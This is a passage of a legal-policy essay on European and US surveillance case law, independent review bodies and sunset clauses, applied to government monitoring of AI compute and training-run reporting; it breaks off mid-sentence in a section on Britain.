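In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), five lawyers challenged a German law that let the authorities open mail and tap phones without telling the people concerned afterwards. The Court accepted that espionage and terrorism can make such powers necessary "under exceptional conditions", according to its *Mass surveillance* factsheet. But it warned that secret surveillance could destroy democracy in the name of defending it, and required effective guarantees against abuse. It found no violation, largely because two independent bodies supervised the German system.

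Germany later expanded the same law. From 1994 its foreign intelligence service could scan international calls for catchwords linked to terrorism, arms trafficking and other serious crimes. A journalist and a man who took phone messages for her complained in *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006). In the decision, available on BAILII, the Court drew on its earlier wiretapping cases for six things that a statute must set out:

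1. the offences that can lead to interception;
2. the categories of people whose calls the state may intercept;
3. a time limit;
4. the procedure for examining, using and storing the data;
5. the precautions for passing data to others;
6. the circumstances in which officials may or must erase the data.

The German law covered all six. For instance, each order lapsed after three months unless the authorities applied again, and officials had to check every six months whether they still needed the data. The Court rejected the complaint.

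*Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) had the opposite result. Zakharov, a magazine editor, complained that Russia required mobile operators to install equipment that let the security service listen to anyone's calls. He could not prove that anybody had listened to his. The Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that hears the most important cases, unanimously found a violation. It accepted that the mere existence of a secret surveillance measure can, under certain conditions, make someone a victim, as the Human Rights Law Centre's *Secret surveillance in Russia violates the right to privacy* explains. By the same reasoning, a cloud customer might be able to challenge a monitoring law without proving that an official ever opened their records.

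The Grand Chamber applied the six requirements to surveillance for national security as well as for criminal investigations. It also examined who supervised the surveillance, whether people learned of it afterwards and what remedies they had. Russia's arrangement was especially open to abuse because the security service did not have to show the operator a court order. An authority with its own login to a cloud provider's usage database would create the same risk of abuse.

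### The choice made in 2021

On 25 May 2021 the Grand Chamber decided two cases about bulk interception, which means copying the traffic on a communications channel and then searching it. Campaign groups, journalists and others brought one of them, against the United Kingdom, after Snowden's leak. The British agency GCHQ tapped a small share of the roughly 100,000 channels that carry the world's internet traffic. One of its systems looked for identifiers of known targets, such as an email address, and another ran more complex searches.

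In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Court found three fundamental defects in this system. An independent body, not a government minister, should have approved the warrants. The applications did not state what categories of search terms GCHQ would use. Search terms that singled out a particular person did not need prior approval. According to the press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021), the judges unanimously held that the system violated Article 8, but by 12 votes to 5 they accepted Britain's rules for receiving intelligence from foreign agencies.

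In the Swedish case, a non-profit law centre, Centrum för rättvisa, challenged the powers of the National Defence Radio Establishment, a government agency that conducts signals intelligence through bulk interception (European Court of Human Rights, 2021). Unlike Britain, Sweden required an independent court to authorise interception in advance. A smaller panel of judges found no violation in 2018 (Voorhoof, *European Court of Human Rights (Grand Chamber)*, 2021), but the Grand Chamber disagreed in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021). It found that Sweden had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, did not require officials to consider individuals' privacy before sharing intelligence abroad, and had weak review after the event.

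Neither judgment forbids bulk interception in itself. Because hostile groups can use technology to avoid detection, the European Court of Human Rights gave states wide latitude to decide whether they need bulk interception, but less in how they run it. The Court also relaxed two of the six earlier requirements. An agency looking for unknown threats cannot name the offence or the suspects beforehand, so the law must instead state the grounds for interception and the circumstances in which it may affect someone. The agency also does not need reasonable suspicion against each person.

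The Court required "end-to-end safeguards" for bulk interception, which it divided into four stages: collecting the data, searching them automatically, having an analyst examine the results, and keeping or sharing what the analyst finds. The Court did not consider copying traffic and immediately discarding part of it a particularly significant interference with privacy, but it found that the interference grows with each stage and that the need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst studies a particular person. An independent body must therefore approve the aim and scope at the start, and officials must reassess necessity and proportionality at every stage. Independent supervisors must monitor the operation, and an independent body must be able to review it afterwards.

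### Metadata and the critics

The British government defended looser rules for metadata. The European Court of Human Rights replied that every piece of content comes with several pieces of metadata, which can reveal a person's location, contacts and browsing even if the content is encrypted. In bulk, metadata can give an intimate picture of someone's life. The Court therefore applied the same safeguards to both kinds of data but did not require identical rules. For example, it accepted that GCHQ could keep unselected metadata for several months while deleting unselected content within days, because analysts need time to piece small clues together.

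A government therefore could not assume that compute usage records need only weak protection because they contain no code. But the reasoning applies less well to chip-hours than to login times and IP addresses, because chip-hours do not reveal whom a customer communicates with.

Judge Pinto de Albuquerque thought the Court had been too lenient. He voted to find a violation but rejected the core of the Court's reasoning and called its language "inadmissibly vague". He counted 23 European states that explicitly or implicitly prohibit untargeted bulk interception, and only seven that practise it. He would have allowed interception only of people under reasonable suspicion, with a judge involved from beginning to end. Applied to compute, his standard would rule out classifying every customer's workload, but it would not necessarily prevent laboratories from reporting on themselves.

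Three other judges, Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak, agreed with the result on bulk interception but criticised the method. The majority had judged each system as a whole, so a strong safeguard could make up for a weak one. The three judges wanted minimum safeguards that every system must have, however strong its other safeguards are. They also thought that collection is already a significant interference, since every later stage depends on it and people who suspect surveillance may change how they behave. *Big Brother's Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021), a post on Verfassungsblog, also takes the view that the two judgments normalised mass surveillance.

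The critics are right that an overall assessment makes the law less predictable. A ministry drafting a compute law cannot tell from these judgments which missing safeguard would make the law fail the assessment. Still, the British system did fail it. The Court praised the system's supervision and complaints tribunal but held that these could not make up for the lack of independent authorisation and the poor control over search terms.

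### The eight criteria applied to compute

The European Court of Human Rights replaced the six requirements with eight criteria for bulk interception. Suppose a government adopts a simple rule that requires compute providers to verify every customer, keep the records for at least two years, and report any customer whose training run exceeds 10^26 FLOP. The rule also lets the authority ask providers for more information about reported customers. If a court applied all eight criteria, the rule would do well on the first two and badly on most of the others.

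1. *Grounds.* The law must define the reasons for monitoring. Britain's grounds were national security, serious crime, and economic well-being where it affected national security. The Court found them fairly broad but acceptable if the other safeguards were strong enough. The plain rule would therefore pass if its statute named an aim such as preventing attacks that could cause mass deaths. An economic aim would be riskier. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque warned that Britain's economic ground could permit industrial espionage.

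2. *Persons covered.* People must be able to tell in what circumstances the monitoring may affect them. GCHQ had to choose the bearers most likely to carry foreign communications of intelligence interest, and the Court could hardly imagine a tighter limit. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is much more exact, so the plain rule passes. The duty to verify every customer also passes, because it is clear, although its breadth would count against it in the assessment of proportionality. A vague phrase such as "potential capabilities", from the 2024 US draft rule, might well fail.

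3. *Authorisation.* A body independent of the executive, though not necessarily a court, must approve the operation. It needs to know the purpose and which channels the agency will tap. For compute, it would need to know which providers have to supply which records. The plain rule fails, because the authority decides for itself when to ask for more. One can object that parliament has already authorised the automatic reports, which leave officials no choice. That is a fair answer for the reports but does not cover the follow-up questions. The authority should also record each approval. In February 2025 the Court ruled against Ukraine over phone taps and covert video of three officials accused of corruption. According to ASIL, the American Society of International Law, the authorities had no documented legal authorisation or justification for them.

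4. *Selection, examination and use.* The law must control how officials search the data and what they do with the results. A search for all customers with more than 10,000 chips is a general query, and an independent body could approve that type of query in advance. A search for a named customer needs a written justification, which another official must check beforehand. GCHQ's analysts did write justifications, using a drop-down menu and a few words of their own, but nobody had to approve them first. The plain rule contains no such controls and fails. It would also leave the newspaper with the leaked files exposed, because an official could look for its upload by size and date without entering any name. In the part of the judgment on press freedom, the Court required a judge or similar independent body to approve search terms that would probably bring up confidential journalistic material.

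5. *Sharing.* The law must say when officials may pass the data on and with what precautions. Before sending intercepted material abroad, a state has to make sure that the recipient will store it securely and limit further disclosure, though the recipient's protection need not be equally strong. Independent control of these transfers is also necessary. The plain rule fails because it would let the authority send a laboratory's records to an allied government or a trade ministry on any terms it liked. Sharing within a state can be lawful if the safeguards are adequate. In April 2025 the Court accepted that the Dutch competition authority could use data from a criminal investigation against companies suspected of price-fixing, as ACA-Europe's *Flash News* (2025) reports.

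6. *Duration, storage and erasure.* The law must limit how long monitoring lasts and how long officials keep the data. British warrants ended after three or six months unless the minister renewed them, and the normal maximum for keeping data was two years. During the case the government disclosed that it usually deleted material within months, and the Court wanted those shorter periods in public rules. The plain rule fails because it sets a minimum period for keeping records and no maximum. The Swedish case adds a useful detail. Material without personal data also needs a rule on destruction, so a compute law should require the authority to delete a company's chip-hours as well as its employees' names.

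7. *Supervision.* An independent authority must check that officials follow the rules, and must have power to deal with violations. To make this possible, officials have to keep detailed records at every stage. The Court was satisfied with Britain's supervisor, a former senior judge to whom the agencies had to give any document he needed. The plain rule fails, because nobody outside the compute authority would see how it used the reports.

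8. *Review afterwards.* Anyone who suspects unlawful monitoring must have an effective remedy. The state need not notify people if they can complain on suspicion alone, but the body that hears them must be independent of the executive, give reasons and make binding decisions. Sweden's inspectorate fell short, partly because it had to review activities that it had itself supervised. The plain rule passes only in part. A large laboratory will probably know that its provider has reported it and can go to an ordinary court, but a small customer who never learns of the authority's questions may have nowhere to complain.

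### Which regime fits compute

A plain KYC and reporting rule would fail at least five of the eight criteria, but a court might not apply them. Governments collect tax returns and factory inspection reports without asking an independent body to approve each one. The European Court also accepted the Norwegian tax office's demand in *Bernh Larsen*, where the companies had notice and could appeal.

The Court demands more in surveillance cases because of their secrecy and scale. People who do not know that the state is watching them cannot object, so the procedure has to protect them. When an agency collects data about everyone, most of the people affected are of no interest to it. These two factors give a rough ranking of compute measures. The table argues by analogy, since no judgment has decided which standard applies to any of these measures.

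| Measure | Closest precedent | How much the person knows | Likely standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | Tax audit (*Bernh Larsen*) | Everything in the report | Clear law, limits on use and access to a court |
| List of verified customers | SIM-card register (*Breyer*) | That they are on the list | The same, with controls on who may search it |
| Provider's report on a customer | British rules on data held by phone and internet companies | Perhaps nothing | Unsettled, but probably more than for a business report |
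| Classification of every customer's workload | Bulk interception | At most that the system exists | Probably all eight criteria |
| Secret content inspection | Examination of intercepted messages | Nothing | All eight, applied most strictly, or the rules for targeted surveillance |

The full list may therefore apply only from workload classification upwards. Classification has much the same stages as bulk interception. A system records signals from everyone's machines, software sorts them, and an official examines the few customers whom the software flags. A court might set a lower standard for readings such as power draw, which are not communications, if nobody links them to a customer's name. The case for a lower standard is much weaker once an official links the readings to a name to investigate that customer.

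It is harder to tell which safeguards apply to reports from compute providers, and *Big Brother Watch* gives little guidance. In that case, the Court also found a violation in the rules under which British authorities obtained metadata from phone and internet companies, which, like cloud providers, hold records that the state wants. But that finding depended on EU law. Britain had conceded that EU law allowed access only to combat serious crime and required prior independent review, and its own rules met neither requirement. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether Article 8 itself requires such a review.

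*Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (2026) is the best recent evidence that the Court will extend its safeguards to new methods. Regulations from 2008 allowed Bulgaria's security agency to place its officers in other organisations under ordinary job titles, initially only if the organisation consented. In 2018 the government removed the consent requirement and extended the power to private associations and most professions. The agency's head could decide on a placement alone. Green Alliance, an environmental association, challenged the regulations without showing that it had an agent among its staff.

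Bulgaria argued that its agents were not conducting surveillance because they could not use recording devices. The Court still applied its principles on covert surveillance by analogy and found that the regulations lacked the minimum safeguards. The judges unanimously found that Bulgarian law offered no effective guarantees against arbitrary action (Vassileva, 2026, *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria*). The association relied on its rights to home and correspondence, which companies can also claim. A government therefore cannot assume that chip records fall outside these safeguards just because they are not intercepted messages.

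The judgment gives less support for applying the full list of safeguards to developers' own reports, because a laboratory that files a report knows what it has disclosed, while an organisation with a hidden agent does not know that the state is watching. *Podchasov*, the 2024 judgment on encrypted messages, also concerned a power that the state could use without the user's knowledge. The recent case law therefore extends the safeguards to new forms of secret monitoring but does not treat ordinary business reporting as surveillance.

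A legislature that is unsure about provider reports could include most of the safeguards anyway. A date for deletion, a log of searches and a list of permitted recipients would add little to the authority's work, and it would still receive every report. Independent authorisation is more burdensome because it takes time and requires people who understand the technology. But if the reporting threshold covers only a handful of companies, an independent body could examine each request for further records, which would be impossible for an agency like GCHQ that makes thousands of searches a week.

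## Independent authorisation and review

How well independent review protects people depends on who does it, what they can see and what they can stop. A statute can formally meet a requirement for independent approval by creating a body that never refuses anything. The European Court of Human Rights' criteria for bulk interception call for outside checks at three stages: authorisation beforehand, supervision while the programme runs, and a hearing for complaints afterwards. A body that carries out more than one of these checks can end up reviewing its own work, as Sweden's inspectorate did.

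Independence is partly a matter of appointment and tenure. A reviewer who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it, and one whom a minister can dismiss has a stronger reason. Money matters too, since a government can starve a body that it cannot abolish. A reviewer also needs access to secret files, because otherwise the agency chooses the evidence. And a reviewer who can only advise depends on someone else to act on the advice. Four existing bodies combine these features differently:

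| Body | Who appoints members, and for how long | Can it stop a measure? | Technical expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | The Chief Justice picks 11 federal judges for a single seven-year term | Yes | Outside advisers in some cases |
| UK Judicial Commissioners | The prime minister, for three years, renewable | Yes | An advisory panel |
| Dutch review board (TIB) | The government, from parliament's nominees, for six years, renewable once | Yes | One of its three members |
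| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The president, with the Senate's consent, for six years | No | Its members and staff |

### The American surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves secret surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists. Critics call it a rubber stamp because it refused only about a dozen of some 34,000 applications in its first three decades.

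The newer statistics explain part of that record. Government lawyers normally have to submit a draft at least seven days before they want a decision. If the court raises concerns, they can change the draft or withdraw it, so many weak applications never become final ones. The Justice Department (2026) told Congress that in 2025 the court approved electronic surveillance in all 250 final applications that requested it. But of 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches, the court granted 157, modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused 3 entirely. So 39% were not granted as proposed, though the figures don't show whether a typical change was important or trivial.

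The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court normally hears only from the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The judges had approved all four applications, and nobody at the hearings had the job of challenging them.

Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside advisers, mainly for new or important legal questions. It must publish how many it appoints, their names, and how often it decides that an adviser would not be appropriate, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. An adviser can challenge the government's reading of the law, but will find it harder to notice when a fact is missing from a file the FBI compiled.

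The court has been harsh when it learned of violations. In 2009 Judge Reggie Walton found that for more than two years the NSA had compared incoming phone records with a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the required standard of suspicion. He made the agency seek the court's approval for individual searches. Judges had repeatedly renewed the phone-records programme without knowing how the NSA was using it, and they found out because the government told them. A 2022 opinion described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of data, including data collected under Section 702, the power to collect foreigners' communications that lapsed in 2026.

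The FBI can demand certain customer and financial records without going to the court by issuing a national security letter, which one of its own officials signs. The Justice Department counted about 29,200 requests in these letters in 2025, including 7,680 for subscriber information alone. In the same year the government made three applications to the court for business records, and the court modified all three. If a compute law required a judge's approval for usage records but left officials a quicker route to the same data, they would probably favour the quicker route to a similar degree.

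One defect of the American model, the target's absence from the hearing, is easier to avoid when monitoring compute. A terrorism suspect cannot attend without learning of the surveillance. But a laboratory already knows that it had an incident, so it can usually attend and argue its case when an authority requests its transcripts. An adviser would need to argue for the absent party only when the request is secret, such as one to a cloud provider about a customer suspected of hiding a run.

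### Ministers and judges in Britain

Britain changed its system while *Big Brother Watch* was before the European Court of Human Rights. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister still signs the most intrusive warrants, but a Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve them before they take effect. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads the Judicial Commissioners, to decide.

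The system covers far more than spying and applies to over 600 public authorities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th December 2025* (2025). Authorities obtained just under 360,000 authorisations in 2023, and the total has been growing by 9–10% a year, according to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) in *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025). Most authorisations concern communications data, such as who called whom, and specialist officials rather than judges decide them. The judges refused few of the applications they saw.

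Low refusal rates may reflect careful applications. Leveson's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024* finds a generally strong culture of compliance. The low rates may also reflect the legal standard, because commissioners apply the principles of judicial review, under which a judge checks a minister's reasoning rather than simply deciding the matter afresh.

Judicial approval did not catch the worst known failure. For years MI5, the domestic intelligence service, stored intercepted data without proper controls on copying and deletion, while assuring those who approved its warrants that its safeguards were sound. The commissioner learned of the problem from MI5 in 2019 and sent inspectors. In 2023 the tribunal for surveillance complaints held that MI5 had acted unlawfully. A judge who approves the use of chip records would be just as vulnerable to false assurances about where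 an authority stores them, so someone has to inspect the storage on site.

British commissioners have reasonably secure tenure during a term, since removing one normally takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament. But their terms are short and renewable, and in 2025 the prime minister reappointed three commissioners for another three years (IPCO, 2025). Nothing suggests that the prospect of reappointment influenced their decisions, though a compute law could easily remove any doubt by appointing commissioners for a single, longer term.

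### The Dutch board and its engineer

The Netherlands has come closest to building the kind of body that compute monitoring would need. Since 2018, its intelligence services have needed approval from a three-member board, the TIB, for their most intrusive operations after the minister has signed them. At least two members must be experienced judges. The third seat has gone to technical experts, who could ask, for example, whether hacking a server might crash it or expose its other users.

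The board refused only a small share of requests, but some refusals were important. The law required interception to be "as targeted as possible". The board applied this strictly to requests to tap internet cables, and the services complained that they could hardly use a power parliament had given them. They also argued that foreign hackers switch servers faster than a board can approve each new target. Neither side could take the disagreement to a court, because the board's decisions were final.

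Parliament eventually passed a temporary law, in force since July 2024, for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. It moved some checks from the board to a second body, the CTIVD, which supervises operations as they run and can now order the services to stop. It also allowed appeals to the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court. Bert Hubert, the board's technical member, had resigned in 2022 because he thought the plan would leave little of his role.

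Both sides had a point. An operation that changes daily is hard to judge from a form written weeks earlier, so supervision by someone with the power to stop it can work better. But a supervisor who intervenes after an improper hack cannot undo it. Compute monitoring involves both situations. A developer suspected of splitting a training run may move between providers every few days, so it would make sense for one approval to cover its accounts at every provider, with an inspector monitoring each extension. But once officials have copied a hospital's data from a cloud server, nobody can restore its secrecy, so approval has to come first. An appeal court would also have settled the meaning of "as targeted as possible" sooner, and phrases like "evidence of a hidden run" will cause similar disputes.

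### The board that lost its quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose reports found little benefit in the phone-records programme, can read classified files but can only make recommendations. It was also easy to disable.

On 21 January 2025, a White House official emailed Democratic members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). All three Democrats lost their seats, leaving the Board with one member (Hendrix, 2025, *Watching the Watchers*). It needs at least three for a quorum, according to the privacy group EPIC (2025).

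Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Members serve six-year terms, but the statute does not expressly forbid the president to dismiss them, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). In May 2025 Judge Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's violations in 2009, held that the Board's design implied protection from dismissal at will and ordered both men reinstated. He wrote that such dismissals would make members "beholden to the very authority" they oversee, as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

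The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order on 1 July. It thought the government would probably win, because senior executive-branch officers serve at the president's pleasure unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. According to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025), LeBlanc and Felten reply that Congress did so by giving members fixed, staggered terms and removing the law's reference to the president's "pleasure".

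The appeals court then paused the case to await the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which concerned a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the justices ruled by six votes to three that Congress cannot protect the commission's members from dismissal, even with an express clause. The ruling does not settle the Board's case, because the Supreme Court left open whether Congress can protect members of bodies that exercise no executive power. The Board writes no rules for companies and fines nobody, so the dismissed members have a decent constitutional argument, but they also have to show that the statute protects them. In mid-November 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the court to defend the Board's independence.

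*Slaughter* limits how far an American compute law can protect reviewers from being removed without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by issuing regulations or suing companies. A commission that both regulated laboratories and reviewed the monitoring of them could therefore probably not have protected members. Protection would be uncertain even for a specialist tribunal within the executive branch, because the justices did not decide that question. The safer choice is a court of ordinary federal judges, who hold their posts for life, with engineers on its staff.

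The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules as another way for Congress to limit presidential control, since an agency without enough members cannot act. For the Oversight Board, the quorum rule had the opposite effect. The Board's job was to criticise, so emptying its seats silenced it while the surveillance continued. If officials instead need a body's approval before they can use a power, they cannot use it while the body's seats are empty, and the government has a reason to fill them. A compute law should therefore provide that no intrusive measure can begin or continue without a working review body.

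### What a compute review body would decide

Such a body need not approve each training-run report, since the statute makes those automatic. Its approval is useful where officials have a choice, as in this sketch:

| Decision | Approval |
|---|---|
| Routine report by a developer | None, because the statute requires it |
| Search criteria, and the list of records that providers must supply | Before first use, then once a year |
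| Questions to a provider about a named customer | One judge, beforehand |
| Any move to a more intrusive measure | Judges, with a written assessment by an engineer |
| Each inspection of content | The same, after hearing the laboratory or an adviser for the absent customer |
| Order to freeze existing records in an emergency | Within 48 hours afterwards |

The body's workload would be small. By the rough estimate given earlier, 11 developers will have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026. If each led to two requests for content a year, the body would receive 22 requests a year and have more than two weeks for each.

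The engineers would check claims that sound plausible to a lawyer. Suppose an authority asks to read a laboratory's files because it suspects that 20,000 H100 chips completed an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP in three months. At the usual assumption of 30% efficiency, those chips would perform only 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. Reaching 10^26 would require about 65% efficiency. An engineer would quickly notice this and ask whether the laboratory had other chips, or had used 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process. If the authority had no answer, the judges could refuse the request or allow access only to the invoices.

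A separate team should carry out inspections, with its own access to both the providers' systems and the government's. If providers' logs show 40 disclosures in a year and the authority's log shows 37 approved requests, three disclosures need explaining, and an inspector who could see only the authority's log would miss them. Complaints should go to a third body, probably an ordinary court, and the inspectors should have the power to bring cases there on behalf of customers who don't know their records were seen.

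### Three objections

Approval rates are poor evidence of whether reviewers scrutinise requests, though critics who expect automatic approval usually cite them. If one request in 20 is flawed, a reviewer who catches 80% of flawed requests refuses 4% of all requests. Once the agency learns what will fail and only one request in 200 is flawed, the same reviewer refuses 0.4%, which is hard to distinguish from the record of a reviewer who approves everything without reading it.

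A better test is for the inspectors to slip a few invented requests with known defects into the queue each year and publish how many the judges catch. The body should publish the outcomes of draft requests as well as final ones, as the American court now does in its statistics. It would still be reasonable to suspect capture where the judges hear only from the government, so the adviser should by default take part in secret cases.

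Delay is a more serious worry with AI, because agents can do damage within hours. But in the attack on Hugging Face, late detection slowed the response, and a faster judge would not have helped. A company also needs no warrant to shut down its own agents, and a provider can freeze records before anyone has permission to read them. Existing law offers models for the urgent cases that still need authorisation. British ministers can issue an urgent warrant that a judge must review within three working days, and the US Attorney General can start emergency surveillance and then apply to the court within seven days. Seven days is too long for monitoring compute, but a judge on call could decide within hours. The judge would have less evidence, so an urgent approval should expire after a few days unless the full panel confirms it.

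The objection about experts is the hardest to answer. Few people outside the large laboratories have supervised a frontier training run, and those who have may own shares in a laboratory or hope to return to one. They could be too lenient with a former employer, or take too much interest in a competitor's files. The Dutch board's technical members also came from industry. Ronald Prins had co-founded the security company Fox-IT and Hubert the software company PowerDNS, and their backgrounds did not make the board compliant. But the intelligence officers whose work they reviewed were not their former colleagues.

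Banning everyone with industry experience would leave the judges with nobody who could check the technical calculations. It seems better to require engineers to sell their industry shares, keep them off cases about recent employers and bar them from joining a laboratory for a year or two after they leave the role. These rules will deter some good candidates unless the pay is generous. Universities and government testing institutes can supply other engineers, though they will know less about the newest clusters. The engineers should advise but not vote, and they should put their assessments in writing so that the judges have to explain any disagreement and a second engineer can check the work later.

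## What sunset clauses have achieved

Reviewers can stop officials from misusing a monitoring power, but only the legislature can decide whether the power should still exist. A sunset clause forces that decision by ending the power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In the United States, opponents of a permanent power need the House, the Senate and usually the president to repeal it, whereas supporters of an expiring power need all three to keep it. Lawmakers often pass these laws in the weeks after an attack, and the expiry date postpones the final decision until they know more.

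A sunset clause works as intended only if the power actually ends when nobody renews it and lawmakers learn how it has performed before they vote. Surveillance laws have often failed to meet one or both of these conditions.

### Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and put an expiry date of December 2005 on 16 of its surveillance provisions. In 2006, after two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent. Section 215, which let the FBI obtain business records, kept an expiry date and also became the legal basis for bulk collection of phone records. Congress extended it again in December 2009, as part of a defence spending bill, and three more times by May 2011.

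During these renewals, the public did not know that the government was collecting phone records in bulk. Some representatives may not have known either, because the House intelligence committee did not circulate a classified briefing paper about it in 2011. Snowden's leak revealed the collection in 2013. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that Section 215 had never authorised it. The section expired on 1 June, and a day later Congress revived it in a form that ended the programme. Congress had to vote at each deadline, but bulk collection survived until lawmakers had to defend it in public.

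The last extension of Section 215, in a stopgap spending bill, ran to 15 March 2020. The House and Senate then passed different versions of a renewal, President Trump threatened a veto, and Congress never revived the power. The FBI went back to an older law that covers only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms. However, a savings clause lets it keep using Section 215 in investigations that began before the lapse. If the FBI opened an investigation of a foreign spy service in 2019, it could still demand new records for that investigation today.

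### Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act

Section 702 lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies. The surveillance court approves this collection once a year and does not rule on each target. Congress created the power in 2008 and has set a new expiry date at every renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Congress has also made most of its changes to the power when renewing it.

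| Renewal | New expiry date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | None |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | Written procedures for searching the data, and some limits on the FBI |
| December 2023, in the defence bill | 19 April 2024 | None |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | Stricter rules for FBI searches, but more companies covered |
| April 2026, twice | 30 April, then 12 June 2026 | None |

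The 2024 renewal shows how a deadline can produce both limits and new powers. Congress banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, and required a senior FBI official to approve most searches for politicians and journalists. But it also extended the law to any service provider with access to equipment that may carry or store communications, with exceptions such as homes and restaurants. That could include a company that only rents out space in a data centre. House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) count more than 50 reforms in the act, while Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told Congress that the act vastly expanded the programme's potential reach.

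The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The approaching deadline probably contributed to the fall, because the FBI had to persuade lawmakers that it could follow the rules. Goitein warns that the true number may be much higher, since the FBI has failed to track all its searches.

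### The lapse of June 2026

In April 2026 more than a dozen House Republicans rejected a long renewal, and Congress passed a ten-day extension instead. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long criticised the programme, could have blocked the extension. He let it pass because House colleagues had assured him that expiry would make reform less likely, according to KION, a Californian broadcaster. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal with heavier penalties for abuse by 235 votes to 191 (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026), but the Senate declined to take it up. The next day both chambers passed a second short extension, by 261 votes to 111 in the House (The Washington Times, 2026).

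The final deadlock had little to do with surveillance. Trump had picked Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting intelligence chief, and Democrats refused to support an extension unless he withdrew the choice. ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026) adds that Trump linked his own support to an election bill. A House vote failed on 11 June, and the law lapsed the following night. Lawmakers had run out of time to settle these disputes, and had not concluded that the programme was useless or disproportionate.

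Collection continued anyway because the surveillance court had approved new yearly certifications on 17 March, and a transition clause keeps them valid until they expire, as Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) explains. Companies must still obey the government's directives or face fines of at least $250,000 a day. Yahoo tested an earlier version of the clause in 2008, when it refused a directive after the predecessor law had lapsed. The court ordered it to comply, and Congress later strengthened the clause's wording.

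The clause lets the programme continue for about nine months after its legal basis ended. From March 2027 the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). That would be a large change, because the programme had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, while the court received 257 proposed applications for individual surveillance or searches that year.

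A transition clause is useful because agencies may be in the middle of an operation when a law expires, and companies need to know whether they are still protected from lawsuits. But a few weeks would be enough to wind down most operations. With yearly certifications, a government that applies shortly before the expiry date can delay the effect of any sunset clause by almost a year.

### Renewal through the defence bill

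In November 2026 the intelligence chief, the attorney general and the director of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay endangers lives. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wants to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. More than 25 civil society groups oppose this and want a separate debate, along with a rule requiring officials to get a court order before searching for Americans' communications.

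Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, so the timing of a renewal vote affects the result. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House intelligence committee, supports the programme and wants to renew it before his party takes over. He expects "a very different 702" if Congress waits, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Wyden opposes any renewal this year without major reforms.

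On 18 November it was still undecided whether the defence bill would include Section 702. Congressional leaders have also agreed to add three chip-export measures to the bill, one of which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that the text could appear within days.

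The officials' argument from urgency is weak for now, because the new Congress will have about ten weeks before the certifications expire, enough time for a vote if its leaders want one. Himes gives a more candid reason, but it reverses the purpose of a sunset, because he wants to use the deadline to avoid reconsideration by newly elected lawmakers.

### Britain and France

After the Court of Justice of the EU struck down the Data Retention Directive in April 2014, the British government feared that phone companies would delete their records. Parliament passed the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act in less than a week that July. To make the haste acceptable, Parliament set the act to expire at the end of 2016 and required an independent review of surveillance powers. The reviewer, the barrister David Anderson, published a long, critical report in 2015, and Parliament spent most of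 2016 debating a replacement.
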